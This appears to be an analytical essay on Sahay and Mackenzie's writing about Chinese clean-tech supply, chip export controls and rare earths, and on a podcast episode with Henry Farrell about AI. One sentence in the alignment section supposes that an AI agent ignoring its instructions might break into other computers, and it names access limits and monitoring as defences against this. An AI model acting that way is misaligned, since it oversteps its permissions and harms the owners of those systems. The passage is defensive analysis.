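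Turnbull likewise said that renewables cannot make up for the loss of 15 or 20 million barrels a day within a year. He still expected shortages to change buyers' habits for good, just as people who have lived through a famine never forget hunger.

The fighting over supply may also end before much of the equipment is in place. In June the United States and Iran announced a framework agreement. Chatham House's *Even Hormuz reopening will not resolve Europe’s key energy vulnerability* (2026) warned European governments not to be too relieved, because they would still depend on expensive and insecure gas, and urged them to reduce demand.

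### Is electric power immune to war?

According to the podcast's trailer, Sahay and Mackenzie's *Introducing*, Chinese equipment gives developing countries a cheap energy supply "that's immune to wars and other disruptions". An illustrative example with round numbers shows what is right about this claim.

Suppose two countries each need another 10 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, enough for about three million European homes. The first burns imported gas. If gas costs $10 per million British thermal units and power stations turn half of its energy into electricity, the country pays about $680 million a year. The second buys 6.7 gigawatts of solar panels. At 11 cents per watt, the price Sahay quoted in 2024, the panels cost about $730 million, little more than one year's gas. Mounting, wiring and labour might bring the total to $4 billion, or six years' gas. Panels last about 25 years,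 so the country then has to replace about 4% of them each year.

If a war interrupts trade and the first country loses a fifth of its gas, it loses 2 TWh in the first year, unless it can outbid another buyer for a cargo. The second country could lose access to all new panels and be only 0.4 TWh short after one year. Its shortfall would take five years to reach 2 TWh. In the meantime, it could find another supplier, repair old panels or start making its own.

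But the example doesn't account for nighttime. Turnbull pointed out that a grid with a lot of solar power and little storage has more electricity than it can use at midday and too little in the evening. If the second country generates its evening power from imported gas, a blockade can still disrupt its supply during those hours. Batteries reduce the problem at extra cost, but they can also become scarce in a war. Turnbull feared shortages of the plastics that go into them.

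Solar panels also don't protect a country from every shortage that a closed strait causes. Mackenzie and Sahay note that the war also disrupted supplies of fertilizer, sulphur and helium. And armies can attack the power system directly, as Russia has done by bombing Ukraine's power stations and substations. Rooftop panels are harder to destroy than one large plant, but a factory or hospital usually needs the grid as well.

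China is the most important test because it has electrified faster than any other large economy. It came through the oil shock well and roughly halved its crude imports between February and June 2026. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations discussion *Beyond Drill Baby Drill* credited stockpiles and varied suppliers as well as lower demand, so China's resilience came partly from preparing for disruptions to its oil supply.

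The May essay is worded more carefully than the trailer. Mackenzie and Sahay write that Pakistan's solar boom protected parts of the population "to a degree". Pakistani households and businesses had installed panels and batteries after the 2022 blackouts, and by one estimate this saved the country $12 billion in LNG imports by 2026. That is strong evidence that solar power can soften a fuel shock, but not that it provides immunity.

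### Who pays, and who makes the equipment

Pakistan's experience also shows that a rapid switch to solar can strain public finances. The government's existing contracts require it to pay for coal and gas power stations even if nobody uses their electricity, and it still has to repay the debt that built them. As customers with panels buy less from the grid, those costs fall on the state or on people who can't afford panels. Mackenzie and Sahay acknowledge the burden and urge governments to use the demand for solar power to improve their grids, but they don't say who should pay for the unused plants.

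The cost of credit matters just as much. In the illustrative example, a country that borrows $4 billion over 25 years at 3% interest pays about $230 million a year, a third of the gas bill. At 12%, a rate a poor country might face, it pays about $510 million, and batteries could use up the rest of the saving. Mackenzie and Sahay concede that financing costs will slow developing countries down. They reply that pessimists were wrong about Europe, which did not turn back to fossil fuels after 2022 and by 2024 was getting more power from wind than from gas. However, Europe can borrow far more cheaply than Pakistan, so its experience is weak evidence about countries short of credit.

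They have a better answer to the fear that Asia will burn more coal. In March 2026, shipments of coal for power stations were lower than a year earlier, and coal-fired generation barely changed. One month of data is limited evidence, and Turnbull expected coal to stay useful in Asia alongside renewables and batteries.

Relying on China carries a different kind of risk. Sahay replied in 2024 that an exporter can't switch off a solar panel it has already sold. That argument holds for simple panels, but less well for equipment that connects to the internet. Mackenzie and Sahay's notes for the podcast link to a report that a Chinese carmaker expanding in Canada has ties to a surveillance company under US sanctions. But Jason Bordoff, an energy scholar at Columbia University, told the World Economic Forum's podcast in 2026 that people underestimate how extraordinarily difficult it would be for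 Western countries to build their own industry instead of relying on China's.

Mackenzie and Sahay expect importers to reduce the risk by making more of the equipment themselves. They point out that since October 2025 China has sold more solar cells and other components than finished panels, because many countries now want to assemble the panels themselves. Assembly creates local jobs, but a factory that uses Chinese cells can't operate without them, and the country still doesn't control the most difficult steps.

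Whether host countries gain more than assembly work depends on the terms they negotiate. Larsen told Sahay that some had done a good job and others less so. In Dialogue Earth's *How the Global South can deepen the benefits of Chinese clean tech*, Xue describes a government that gives foreign investors an advantage in bidding for prime land if they promise to transfer technology. *The Green Development Compact* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, goes further, calling for institutions and rules to discipline Chinese capital as well as attract it. Sahay says in the trailer that he had just been in Brazil, advising the government on how to negotiate with China.

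## From supply chains to chips and AI, 2024–2026

In December 2024, just after China banned exports to the United States of several minerals that chipmakers use, Grist interviewed Sahay about the trade war. He named chips, along with electric vehicles, batteries and solar panels, as machines the world needs to fight climate change. Over the next two years, he and Mackenzie wrote often about supply chains but rarely about chips or artificial intelligence. In November 2026, they devoted a podcast season to AI.

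### Controls on chips and controls on metals

Sahay told Grist that each country was restricting exports in the areas where it was strongest. The United States limited chip sales to keep its lead, using export controls, which are legal limits on selling listed goods or technology abroad. China responded by cutting off exports of gallium and germanium, two metals essential to making chips. In clean technology the United States had no lead to keep, so it used tariffs instead. It first imposed them on Chinese solar panels in 2012, and the Biden administration raised the tariff on Chinese electric cars from 27.5% to 100%.

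Sahay was mistaken when he said the United States was having to catch up with an advanced competitor for the first time in its history. In his next sentence, he traced the tools of catch-up growth to Alexander Hamilton, who wanted tariffs and subsidies in the 1790s because American industry was so far behind Britain's.

Sahay's main complaint was that the rivalry between the United States and China was slowing American decarbonization. Tariffs make clean equipment more expensive, and Chinese limits on graphite could delay American battery production, but he didn't explain how the controls on chips affected the climate. He also blamed the rivalry for blocking debt relief, because both countries are large creditors and each refused to write off a poor country's loans unless the other's banks lost more.

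Sahay doubted that protection would last, because protected firms may not learn. He argued that workers become more productive alongside the world's best companies, and in electric cars those were Chinese companies that the United States kept out. The European Union, Brazil and India were inviting them in to train local workers. He didn't extend the argument to chips, where Washington had already done what he advised by promising $6.6 billion for factories in Arizona to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips.

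### Rare earths and the Beijing summit

A month after the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a language model that rivalled American ones. Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value. In Polycrisis Dispatch's *For all the tea in China* (2025), sent out that February, Mackenzie and Sahay still focused on how developing countries could get solar, battery and electric vehicle technology from China. They called the bargaining over technology, market access and finance "green industrial statecraft".

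The Polycrisis Dispatch sent 20 issues between October 2024 and May 2025, and their titles and summaries cover tariffs, gas, elections and climate finance. They mention AI once, in a joke that four out of four chatbots had reluctantly suggested the "daft formula" behind President Trump's tariffs. The Dispatch more often treated technological autonomy as a question about whole economies. *Canada's new non-alignment* (January 2026), for example, discussed what sovereignty means for a country trying to decouple from the United States.

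Phenomenal World covered chip controls more fully outside the Polycrisis column. *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) argues that the controls did at least as much to spur Chinese innovation as to contain it. It reasons that DeepSeek either managed without American chips, which would mean China doesn't need them, or got hold of banned ones, which would mean the controls can be evaded. But DeepSeek reported a third possibility, that it had used an Nvidia chip Chinese companies could buy legally until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023. If so, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about how well the stricter rules work.

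Mackenzie and Sahay came closest to the subject in *The Beijing Pivot*, an essay published in Phenomenal World on 12 June 2026 about the previous month's summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. They argue that the summit ended a decade of economic hostility because the United States had found it could not win. In 2025 China had answered American tariffs by restricting exports of half a dozen minerals, and American makers of weapons, aircraft and electronics soon ran short of rare earths such as yttrium. Trump backed away from the highest tariffs, and China eased the restrictions. New sources of supply take years to develop, even for a rich government.

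The essay mentions "chip wars" once, as part of the hostility that was ending, and AI once, in a list of industries that Chinese local governments promote. But chips are more important to its explanation of China's drive for self-reliance than these brief mentions suggest. Mackenzie and Sahay date Beijing's alarm to 2017, when the first Trump administration penalized the telecoms company ZTE. A more damaging penalty came in April 2018, when Washington forbade American firms to sell parts to ZTE, which couldn't build its equipment without American chips and stopped its main operations within weeks. Sanctions on Huawei followed in 2019. China's commerce ministry responded by setting up the unified system of export controls that China used in 2025.

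Mackenzie and Sahay conclude from the fight over rare earths that the American "restrictionists", who want to cut economic ties with China, have lost to the "cooperationists", who think a broad break is impossible. They take both terms from Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment. By the end of the year, their conclusion looked premature. *How the Nvidia saga hurts China*, published by Engelsberg Ideas in mid-November, predicts that the fallout from a political affair involving the chipmaker will lead to tighter restrictions. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December, describes a choice between deal-making with China and strict enforcement of the controls on chips and computing power, and expects something in between. The rare earths dispute had shown that China could hurt the United States, but not that the United States had lost its hold over advanced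 chips.

The column was still about climate finance less than two months before the AI season. In September, Mackenzie, Sahay and Arun (2026) asked in *Disaster and Constraint* how Nepal could rebuild while borrowing costs were rising and aid was shrinking. A collapse of ice and rock had sent floodwater and debris 100 kilometres downriver and killed more than 1,300 people.

### How a network becomes a weapon

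The AI season's first interview guest was Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins. Sahay had relied on Farrell and Abraham Newman's idea of weaponized interdependence since the 2022 essay on nonalignment.

Farrell and Newman argue that traffic in global networks collects in a few hubs, because a bank or company gains most by connecting where others already have. A state with legal power over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut an opponent out. The standard example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system that banks use to send one another payment instructions. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under European law and American pressure, and Iran found it much harder to get paid for its oil.

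The chip industry has hubs of the same kind. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot* (Farrell, 2026) quotes a New Yorker account of how these machines work. Lasers hit droplets of molten tin 60,000 times a second, and mirrors made by the German company Zeiss collect the ultraviolet light from the explosions. Nobody can copy such a machine quickly. In 2019 the Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from shipping one to China.

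In October 2026, Farrell warned that when all governments try to use chokepoints, they all become less secure. He makes the same case with Newman and Yeling Tan in "The Chokepoint Trap", a Foreign Affairs essay with a prediction of "geopolitical calamity" in its subtitle. In June, Mackenzie and Sahay had concluded, more hopefully, that two countries able to hurt each other would come to terms.

Both predictions could be right, one after the other. A truce holds while each side needs what the other sells. But each side also has good reason to use the truce to build its own supply, and the more it builds, the less it loses by starting the next fight. What China did after the ZTE sanctions fits Farrell's prediction better, since ZTE's reprieve in the summer of 2018 didn't persuade Beijing to keep depending on American parts.

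### "Silicon World Order"

*Seven Kings (with Henry Farrell)* (Sahay, 2026) appeared on 3 November in "Silicon World Order", the podcast's second season, which followed a season on electrification. In the episode, Sahay gives two reasons for taking up AI. The first is that AI affects how much energy the world uses and how it generates that energy, which is central to The Polycrisis. The second is the money going into AI, which Sahay says is "not the investment boom we wanted", but since it has arrived, people should ask how to make it work better for them.

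Sahay's years at the Green New Deal Network suggest that he had wanted the boom to be in clean energy. "Great Power Antinomies" reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were together spending $320 billion in 2025, nearly as much as the Inflation Reduction Act provided for energy and climate over ten years. The comparison shows how far AI had overtaken the cause Sahay began with, though only roughly, because the companies' figure is all of their capital spending, while public subsidies also draw in private money.

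The introduction doesn't explain how to make the boom work better. Data centres need a lot of electricity, so their owners could pay for new solar farms, batteries and power lines, or they could keep old gas plants running. If demand for AI falls short, other customers may have to pay for the plants and lines that utilities built to serve it. Pakistan has a similar problem with the coal and gas stations that its solar boom left idle.

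Mackenzie says that AI is daunting and that the season will examine it through "six lenses", drawing on what the two already know from other fields. She names four of them, which treat AI as a geopolitical battleground, a "climate killer", a source of horrifying new weapons, and a help or hindrance to economic development. The Farrell episode adds a fifth, the political economy of AI, meaning who pays for it and who has power over it, but she does not name the sixth.

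The episode's title comes from what Sahay calls the "seven tech kings". He names five: Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg's Facebook, Jeff Bezos's Amazon, Sam Altman's OpenAI and Eric Schmidt's Google. He says they are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and backed Donald Trump in 2025. The claim about Trump fits some of them badly. Musk spent more than $250 million to help elect him, whereas Amazon, Google and Meta each gave $1 million to the inauguration. Schmidt left the board of Google's parent company in 2019 and has long donated to Democrats.

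Sahay asks Farrell, the guest, about the kings' "political project". Farrell accepts the phrase but says such projects are always messier and more contingent in their details. His account corrects the picture of seven kings acting together. The episode notes, which Sahay and Mackenzie both sign, summarize him as saying that there is no orchestrated campaign against regulation. Venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are fighting the big AI laboratories over regulation.

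### Farrell's account of AI

Farrell prefers to start with the three forces he sees driving the boom: the enormous cost of training the most advanced models, grandiose visions of the future taken from science fiction, and physical infrastructure such as data centres and Nvidia's chips. The first depends on a belief that the important work happens at the frontier, where models are largest. Farrell says this belief "may or may not turn out to be right". He had already discussed both economic coercion and Silicon Valley ideology with Krugman more than a year earlier, in *Talking With Henry Farrell* (Krugman, 2025).

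His central claim, developed with colleagues, is that large AI models are social and cultural technologies, like the older examples of markets and bureaucracies, and that people should stop treating them as intelligent agents. A market condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into a price. A tax office reduces a family's life to a few boxes on a form. A language model condenses a vast amount of human writing into something people can query. Each produces what the episode notes call a "lossy JPG" of society, after the image format that saves space by discarding detail. On this view, people should ask what the model leaves out and who controls it, much as they would ask about a census.

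Farrell draws on the American philosopher John Dewey to argue that a democracy needs experts and the public to work together, because experts understand what a problem is but the public knows its consequences in a way experts don't. He thinks this cooperation is missing for AI. People are angry about data centres and feel powerless, and they have no institution to take their anger to. Social scientists could help, but he says funders now mostly support research on AI that isn't too critical. Farrell recently wrote an essay on the subject with Alison Gopnik and James Evans, "The Research We Need to Understand A.I. Is Falling Apart". Sahay seems to share the worry, since he asks in his introduction what it means to cut social science during a possible industrial revolution.

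### Does AI discover anything?

The weakest part of Farrell's case is the claim that AI mostly recombines existing knowledge and does little open-ended discovery. "The Mathocalypse" (Scott Aaronson, October 2026) describes results that are hard to reconcile with it. On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, with a version that the proof checker Lean can verify. For many tasks, such as splitting a network so that as many links as possible cross the divide, programs find only approximate answers. The proof implies that even slightly beating the standard approximations is often as hard as solving the problem exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

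Farrell could reply that every proof recombines known steps. That is also true of human mathematicians' proofs, and nobody concludes that mathematicians discover nothing. Once recombination includes constructions that specialists had looked for and missed, calling AI's work "recombination" no longer describes a limit on what it can do.

A narrower version of the claim still holds. Mathematicians had posed the problem and a computer could check the answer, but there is no such check for choosing a worthwhile question or interpreting messy evidence about a society. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Farrell's scepticism fits the open-ended tasks much better than the verifiable ones.

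The description of AI as a social technology doesn't depend on the claim about discovery, since a model can summarize a culture and also prove theorems. But the contrast with agents no longer works, because models can carry out long tasks, unlike a price or a tax form. METR (November 2026), an organization that tests AI models, reports in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that public models succeed about half the time at tasks, largely in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours.

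### How fast will it change things?

Farrell also doubts that AI will transform the economy quickly, because earlier industrial revolutions took decades. American factories could buy electric motors from the 1880s, but most of the productivity gains came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants around the motors.

METR's figures point to a much faster pace. The length of task that models can complete was about an hour in March 2025 and is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. But these figures measure the models' abilities, not how economies use a new machine, which is the subject of Farrell's history. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that the models are improving rapidly but still expect people and organizations to determine how quickly the effects arrive. There was some evidence for that in 2025. "Great Power Antinomies" cites a US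 Census Bureau survey in which fewer than one in ten companies used AI to produce goods or services. The survey is now more than a year old, though, and the models have improved greatly since.

Sahay's work contains a counterexample to the rule that new technologies take decades to spread. Pakistan's solar boom took only a few years, because panels are cheap and buyers don't have to reorganize anything. Some uses of AI also require little reorganization, such as asking a chatbot for advice or having it write software. Others, such as running a hospital, require more, as electrifying factories did. METR and Farrell may therefore both be right about the parts of the economy they have in mind, but a forecast of decades for the whole economy is hard to defend when the technology improves tenfold in a year.

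### Alignment and basic security

Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Farrell thinks researchers at AI labs are so absorbed in creating new intelligent beings that they fixate on alignment and neglect mundane matters such as basic cybersecurity.

The two problems overlap more than this allows. An AI agent that ignores its instructions may break into other computers, and the defences against it include ordinary security measures such as limited access, good passwords and monitoring. Farrell's first structural force also offers a simpler explanation for poor security. A company that has raised billions to stay at the frontier is under pressure to release its models quickly, which can reduce its work on both alignment and security.

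Sahay takes no position on alignment or the risk of an AI catastrophe, either when he introduces Farrell or in the notes. In his introduction, he says Farrell is critical of the "science fiction dystopian fantasies" that frame the debate, without saying whether he himself agrees. The notes contrast Farrell's approach with "scifi-infused visions" of the singularity and of "p(doom)", the probability that AI brings disaster. This wording suggests sympathy for Farrell, but it isn't an argument that the probability is low.

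### Renting a model or owning one

Farrell sees two possible futures for the industry. In one, a few frontier companies supply AI much as utilities supply electricity. In the other, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, spread so widely that governments struggle to regulate them.

The difference matters greatly to the countries Sahay usually writes about. "Great Power Antinomies" argues that AI gives them little chance to repeat China's rise, because foreign companies lease access and keep the know-how. If a government depends on a leased service, the supplier can threaten to cut it off. A downloaded model is safer because the supplier can't take it back, just as it can't take back an installed solar panel. "Great Power Antinomies" holds that open weights still don't remove the dependence. It has a point, because a panel needs only sunlight, while a downloaded model needs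 a steady supply of power and chips that very few companies can make.
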